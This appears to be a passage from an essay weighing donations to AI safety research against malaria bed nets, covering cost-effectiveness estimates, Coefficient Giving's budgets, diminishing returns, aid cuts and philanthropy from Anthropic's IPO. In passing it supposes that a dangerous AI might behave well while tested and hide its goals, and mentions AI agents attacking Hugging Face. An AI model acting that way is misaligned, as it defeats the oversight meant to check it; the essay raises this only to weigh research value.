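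To turn such a result into a figure for catastrophe, one has to multiply it by several quantities that nobody has measured. The table shows how this might work for a $1 billion programme, first with fairly hopeful guesses and then with guesses a third as large. All the guesses are only illustrative.

| Question | Hopeful guess | A third of that |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the danger comes from failures like these? | 10% | 3.3% |
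| How much of that would the methods remove in a dangerous system? | 50% | 17% |
| How likely are developers to use them? | 50% | 17% |
| How likely is it that nobody else would have found them in time? | 20% | 6.7% |
| Share of the danger removed | 0.5% | 0.006% |

If the risk is 5%, the programme lowers it by 0.025 percentage points under the optimistic estimates, about ten times the reduction needed to do as much good as bed nets. Under the lower estimates, the reduction is 0.0003 percentage points, and bed nets do about eight times as much good as the programme. Being three times too optimistic on each question is an easy mistake to make, and it is enough to change which option does more good.

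Experiments on current models give only indirect evidence about whether safety methods will work on dangerous future systems. Researchers fix failures they already know about, in systems they can control. A dangerous system might notice that people were testing it and behave well until they stopped. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* argues that, at current levels of theory, an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. The strategy is therefore to fund technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to systems far more capable than people. By that standard, most measured progress on today's models would count for little. Others expect dangerous systems to develop step by step from present ones, in which case methods that work now are a good place to start. Experiments on current models can't settle this disagreement.

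### Research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also increase the danger if it helps companies build powerful systems sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money and talent into the race to build powerful AI.

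Safety research can lose a large benefit if it also speeds up AI even slightly. In one of Bostrom's cases, research removes a tenth of the danger each year. If dangerous AI arrives a month early, researchers lose a month of work, which leaves the danger about 0.9% higher. A $1 billion programme that prevented 1% of catastrophes but brought AI forward by a month would therefore lose nearly all of its value.

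However, a month is a lot for $1 billion of safety research to gain, since AI companies spend far more than that on improving their systems. These companies also wanted chatbots that follow instructions, and would probably have found a way to train them before long anyway. If so, the safety researchers deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for making it safer.

Nick Laing, another commenter on the launch of the Cross-Cause Fund, observes that whether people working on AI risk have done good or harm so far is "hotly debated". But a donor doesn't have to fund the average project. A better way to make a model follow complicated instructions improves the product a great deal, while a test of whether a system can help someone make a pathogen improves it very little. For each proposal, the donor can ask whether the result would help a company sell its product.

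Policy grants can also backfire on other grantees. Rethink Priorities points out that many AI grantees try to influence the same few governments, so one clumsy campaign could spoil the others' chances. Malaria programmes in different countries, by contrast, hardly affect one another.

### Work that somebody else would have paid for

If an AI company would have paid for a project anyway, a donor who pays for it has mostly saved the company money. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their models from inventing facts or insulting customers. They have weaker reasons to publish methods that help their rivals, and even weaker reasons to look for evidence that their next model is too dangerous to sell. A donation is therefore more likely to make a difference when it pays for independent testing, or for research whose results companies might not welcome.

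A donation can also lead other donors to give less. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a page about Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, says that major funders will in many cases respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. It considers this good, because those funders can then support other longtermist projects. That is a reasonable answer for a donor who shares their aims, since her $100,000 in effect pays for the best project they had not yet funded, which may be nearly as good. But if a company responds by spending less on safety, it may well use the $100,000 to make its models more capable.

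Suppose $1 billion of research lowers the risk by 0.05 points, but companies would have paid for four-fifths of the same work in time. The donors are then responsible for a reduction of 0.01 points, still four times what they need to match nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, nets were the better gift for a donor who counts only the living, even before allowing for company funding. The prospect of company funding can therefore greatly reduce what donors achieve, but it changes the choice only if research was not far ahead of nets without it.

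There is little evidence on either side about replacement. The main reply is JulianHazell's claim that some organisations would not otherwise exist. Researchers could test this by following up rejected applicants. If most of them found money elsewhere and did the same work, the grants achieved less than they seemed to. Rethink Priorities expects replacement to matter less in small fields and more in well-funded ones, so the problem should grow as funding increases.

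### What money cannot hurry

More money helps only if there is something good to spend it on. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back for a year or two. His team also looked for projects it was missing and was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent ones were ready to fund. JulianHazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this kind of grantmaking, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. At $1 billion, each would have to find good uses for $17 million to $33 million a year.

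Some delays come from the research itself, because ten teams can't finish in a tenth of the time when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A student also needs years and an experienced teacher to become a good researcher, so a donor who expects dangerous AI in three years can't count on students who will be ready in six years.

Rethink Priorities gives each fund a curve that shows how much less every further dollar achieves. Its *Frequently asked questions* says it also holds back some donations, because the model's recommendation for a fund can be several times its present budget, more than the fund could spend within a few months. But the curves don't distinguish between extra money that achieves nothing and extra money that pays for harmful projects. This matters little for malaria nets, because a surplus net is merely wasted. An AI funder in a hurry, however, might fund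 people who speed up the technology or discredit the case for regulating it.

Donors can ease some of these limits by paying to train researchers and hire more grantmakers, though this is slow. If AI systems can do part of the research, funding could also produce progress much faster, because a funder can rent more computers far sooner than it can train more people. People would still have to check the work, most carefully when it comes from a system that might be hiding its goals.

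## How donors divide money between AI and global health

A donor with $1,000 can give it all to malaria nets or all to AI safety, but a funder with billions of dollars has to decide how much each should get. Coefficient Giving has been making this decision for about a decade. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For 2026, Coefficient Giving has set aside $1 billion for programmes that GiveWell recommends, and it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety.

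### Why it doesn't put everything on one cause

Coefficient Giving calls its method worldview diversification, where a worldview is a set of assumptions about whose welfare counts, which evidence to trust and how change happens. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, each with a different priority. One is focused on measurable improvements in people's lives, often among the world's poorest. The other three are focused on preventing global catastrophes, on scientific and technological progress, and on the welfare of animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving finds all four plausible and none clearly much better than the rest, so it divides its money among them.

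One objection to dividing the money is that a funder should give it all to whatever has the highest expected value. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) puts this objection strongly, although it defends the practice. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it about 100 times better in expectation. A foundation also lacks an investor's reason to diversify, since it doesn't go bankrupt when its grants do no good.

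One of Karnofsky's answers is that returns diminish. He guessed that ten times as much money for a cause such as AI safety would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten worldviews to choose from, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. The totals are

one sum for each worldview: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14

all ten sums for the best: 5 × 2 = 10

Spreading the money does more good here. But if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, giving it all the money does more good than an equal split. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate makes AI safety 4,000 times as good as bed nets. A funder who believed that estimate and applied Karnofsky's guess to both causes would do best to give AI over 100,000 times as much money as nets. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns can't justify a split when one option is better by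 orders of magnitude, but he doesn't trust calculations that produce such gaps, and tends to think the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable.

Coefficient Giving now puts more weight on the argument that there is no common scale for comparing worldviews. Karnofsky's example is a campaign to free hens from cages. By his figures, it does about 10,000 times as much good as malaria nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. More data won't settle which assumption is right. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money among worldviews according to how credible each seems overall, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

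The lack of a common scale is a better reason to divide money between global health and hen welfare than between global health and AI safety. Bed nets and AI safety research can both prevent human deaths, so a donor who counts only living people can compare them by the number of deaths they prevent, and her uncertainty is about what the research achieves. The lack of a common scale matters more to a donor who can't decide how to value people who may never exist.

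Dividing the money also requires comparing the two causes. Suppose the last $5,000 spent on nets saves one child, and the last $5,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 20 billion, as it would on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures. A funder that is content with this division treats these results as equally good. If the cost of saving a child then triples and the funder keeps the same division, it treats the same cut in risk as worth a third of a child's life, though nobody's values have changed. A funder that won't put worldviews on one scale can't easily explain why either valuation is right.

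Karnofsky also makes an argument that doesn't need a common scale. Before knowing which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will put some of it into the others' favourite causes. Because returns diminish, the rich person gives up perhaps half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, while each of the others gains a great deal. The idea is attractive, but the result depends on who takes part. If future generations could negotiate, they would presumably ask for more than a quarter or a half of the budget, and longtermists and their critics disagree about whether future generations have a claim to take part.

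The case for diversification does not apply to most donors. Karnofsky says it makes no sense for someone who gives $100 a year, or even $100,000, to diversify, because the gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in any field. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how far to diversify. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, thinks supporting GiveWell's well-tested programmes has some extra value as a balance to riskier grants. Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, thinks cost-effectiveness estimates already include any advantage those programmes have, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

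### What Coefficient Giving spends

The AI figures in the table come mainly from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The separate figures for technical research come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
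|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety research alone | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million part-way through the year |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100 million | about $100 million | $1 billion |

The last row leaves out other global health grants, such as those to fund vaccine research and reduce lead poisoning. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 are averages, because in October 2023 Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell $300 million over three years.

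Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives different figures, taken from a database that Coefficient Giving doesn't run. It reports that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development.

Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI and biosecurity in 2025 add up to $416 million. The remaining $74 million may be policy grants or work on other catastrophes. The totals differ more. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion that year, so the share for long-term risks was probably between 40% and 50%, not the 58% that Jacobin's figures imply. The $150 million for global health is harder to check because at least $160 million is missing from the database and could belong to any cause. If exactly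 that much were missing and all of it had gone to global health, the total for global health would be about $310 million, still less than the $351 million for AI. Jacobin exaggerates the imbalance in 2025 but seems to be right that there was one.

To date, however, global health has received the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium, according to Forbes India. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation for GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, which puts global health at least level with AI. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge, so AI could again receive more than global health in 2027.

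### Is AI safety still neglected?

Effective altruists look for problems that few others fund, because the first donations to a field can fund its best projects. In 2021 this was a strong argument for funding AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill noted that the only major foundation with a focus on AI spent under $30 million a year on it. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than 33 times as much in a year. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

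Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns gives a rough idea of what this growth does. If ten times the money does twice the good, then

good done ∝ (money)^0.3

and 33 times the money does about 2.9 times the good. The last dollar then achieves only about a twelfth of what it would have achieved at the old level of spending. The next table applies this to the cost of saving a living person, using the cautious estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points and the hopeful estimate of 0.05 points.

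| Estimate | Cost per life as first calculated | If the last dollar does a twelfth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $12,000 | $140,000 |
| Hopeful | $250 | $3,000 |

On the hopeful estimate, AI safety still does better than bed nets at $5,000 a life, but its advantage has fallen from twenty times to less than two. The calculation probably overstates the fall, because Greaves and MacAskill's figure was an average over a billion dollars and so already included some decline. Karnofsky was also guessing about the field as it was in 2016.

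AI safety research can also use more money well now that it has more trained people. Berger writes in his letter that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments more useful, so researchers were short of money and people but no longer short of ideas. He gives the example of MATS, a training programme that some students were running as a side project when it received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time.

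But Coefficient Giving also says that there are now more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its biggest constraint is its own staff's time. It encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for the best candidates. A higher salary may bring in a researcher who would otherwise have joined an AI company, but it buys no additional safety when it goes to someone who would have done the work anyway. This is one way returns diminish, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the new money is spent like this.

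Jacobin goes further and says that AI safety is among the least neglected problems in history, since investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. This confuses spending on AI with spending on safety. Investors pay Anthropic mainly to build and sell AI, and Tuna told Forbes India that companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into making AI more capable. A billion dollars for safety is less than 1% of that. The ratio may mean that the danger is growing faster than the work to reduce it, but it doesn't show that the next safety grant will do much good. That depends on whether good projects still lack money.

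### Cuts in government aid

Private funding for AI safety has grown while governments have cut aid to poor countries. GiveWell thinks the 2025 cuts left needs greater than a year earlier, and that needs will keep growing as current and future cuts take effect. In Somalia, for instance, some health centres and mobile clinics closed or reduced services. Coefficient Giving paid $3 million to support them and to keep a reserve of therapeutic food for malnourished children. GiveWell expects this to prevent more than 550 deaths, at less than $5,500 each.

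If all the aid that governments withdrew had been as effective as this grant, every billion dollars of cuts would lead to about 180,000 deaths. The true number must be lower, because GiveWell picks unusually effective programmes and government aid also pays for roads, schools and much else. If the average dollar were a tenth as effective, the figure would be about 18,000. Estimates must also account for what other governments and patients' families pay instead. Careful estimates can therefore differ widely, but on any plausible assumption large cuts to health programmes kill a great many people.

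Private donors have filled only part of the gap. The Against Malaria Foundation alone was about $200 million short for its 2026 distributions. In 2024, GiveWell raised $307 million from donors other than Coefficient Giving, less than the $421 million it had expected. It made $418 million of grants in 2025. Its grants were likely to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

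A cut in government aid makes a private gift to global health more valuable. While a government is paying for a clinic, a donor who offers to fund it changes very little. Once the government stops, the same donation may keep the clinic open. So the argument from neglect, which used to support mainly AI safety, now also supports some of the best-understood work in medicine.

### Money from AI companies

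Much more money may soon be available for both causes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. That valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the price rose 17% on the first day. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they hold about 10% of the company.

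Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth some $75 billion at the same price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports both commitments and adds that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic will match employees' gifts at up to three to one. But the founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable", and all of this giving depends on the share price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A 10% fall in the price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, more than the roughly $10 billion that Good Ventures holds.

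OpenAI has not yet gone public but may do so as early as 2027. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so the amount it can give depends partly on what investors think OpenAI is worth.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The actual giving could be lower. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money. It is also unclear how much will go to poor countries. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that global health is becoming a focus for the company, and International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) predicts that the founders'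 personal giving will move in a similar direction.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) reduces the forecast to three unknowns: the value of the assets, how much of them goes to philanthropy soon, and how much of that goes to global health. Suppose the Anthropic founders donate half of their $112 billion over ten years and a fifth of the donations go to global health. Global health would then receive about $1.1 billion a year, enough to double GiveWell's grants. If the share price halves and global health gets only a tenth, the amount falls by a factor of four, to $280 million a year. The fractions in both scenarios are invented but plausible.

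### Spending before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving is already acting on the forecast. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder wants to save lives now, while doing so costs less than it will once more donors compete for the same programmes. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so funding this year helps them prepare for larger sums later.

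A donor who expects AI to transform the world within ten years can conclude that she should buy malaria nets this year. If AI goes well and makes the world far richer, fewer people will need help from donors later, so a global health fund should spend more of its money now. The fund should also spend sooner if AI goes badly, because many of the people it could have helped later will be dead.

The plan could fail if the expected money doesn't appear, which Coefficient Giving considers quite possible, and about as likely as getting much more than it expects. A charity that hired staff and opened clinics because it expected the surge might then have to close the clinics. Hupfer's warning about abandoning people in poor countries would apply here, since families would lose services they relied on.

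### If saving a child costs $15,000

Berger predicts that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000, according to The Economist. Donors fund the cheapest ways to save children first. When those programmes have enough money, the next donation has to pay for something harder, such as reaching remote villages or treating a less common disease. The higher cost would be a good sign, because it would mean that fewer children were dying from causes that are cheap to prevent or treat.

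Funders have already begun to accept less health benefit per dollar. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving doubled the amount its health grants may spend to add a year of healthy life, from about $50 to $100, and GiveWell lowered its own standard earlier in the year. If a child who survives lives another 60 years, $15,000 per child comes to $250 per year of life, so Coefficient Giving would have to raise its limit again to fund grants at that price.

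If nets cost $15,000 per life saved, $1 billion spent on them would save about 67,000 people. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety research would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0008 percentage points, compared with 0.0024 at the present price of nets per life saved. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.001 points lies between the two. At that figure, research would save a life for $12,000, narrowly beating nets, but nets would still be slightly cheaper per year of life, at $250 against $300.

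But that assumes the new donors give only to global health. If they also give large sums to AI safety, the cost of saving a life through that research will rise too. On the cautious estimate, with the last dollar doing a twelfth as much, the research would save a life for $140,000, and nets would be far better even at $15,000. On the hopeful estimate, the research would save a life for $3,000 and do five times as much good per dollar as nets. The better choice depends on the ratio of the two costs, and nobody knows which will rise faster.

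A donor who accepts Berger's prediction has a good reason to buy nets soon, because her $15,000 would save three children now and only one later. Someone who gives to AI safety may have an equally good reason to hurry, since a grant made after dangerous systems exist could be too late.

### Donors who profit from AI

Jacobin mainly objects that effective altruists fund one another. In its view, AI safety money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small community around the technology industry, while the poor people whose needs justified the movement get less and less. The community is close-knit. Berger says in a footnote to his letter that his wife joined MATS, a programme Coefficient Giving funds, as a research manager in December 2025. Coefficient Giving also hopes that people at the leading AI companies will leave to start organisations it can support.

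Donations can pay one group of people to help another, just as a hospital pays its surgeons well to treat patients. In AI safety, however, nobody can measure whether the work has helped its intended beneficiaries, and the people best able to judge it mostly belong to the same small field as those being paid.

Coefficient Giving's grantmaking does little to ease this worry. The head of the Malaria Consortium told Forbes India that the funder had asked his charity for a "huge" amount of data. By contrast, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant in its AI and biosecurity work now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. A new institute has no results to examine, and quick decisions make sense if the danger is close, but they also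 leave less chance for someone outside the circle to object.

Judgements can differ widely even where there are results. When Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's global health and wellbeing grants in 2025, they nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants, many of them for policy and research, about three times as highly as GiveWell did. In response, it gave the two views equal weight and was slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculations suggested, because it suspected that it favoured its own work. No comparable outside check exists for Coefficient Giving's AI grants.

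Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124 million. His stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025. Earlier that year, he and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, though the foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017.

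Tuna responds to the wider charge by arguing that AI companies won't do enough by themselves. According to Observer, she told an audience at Stanford that they have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make sure people deploy it safely. Philanthropy can pay for what the companies neglect. That is a good argument for funding independent research, regardless of who owns shares in which companies.

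After the transfer, the couple can't get richer if Anthropic does well, so their AI grants pass the test of cost more clearly than before. But Coefficient Giving's funding still depends partly on Anthropic. A rise in Anthropic's share price adds to the money available for Coefficient Giving's causes, and Coefficient Giving is planning its budget around gifts that Anthropic's founders and staff may make. A grant that led to strict regulation of AI companies could therefore reduce its future funding for both malaria nets and AI safety.

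The best evidence of independence from Anthropic would be grants for work that could cost Anthropic money. Coefficient Giving has recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but that work embarrassed OpenAI rather than Anthropic.
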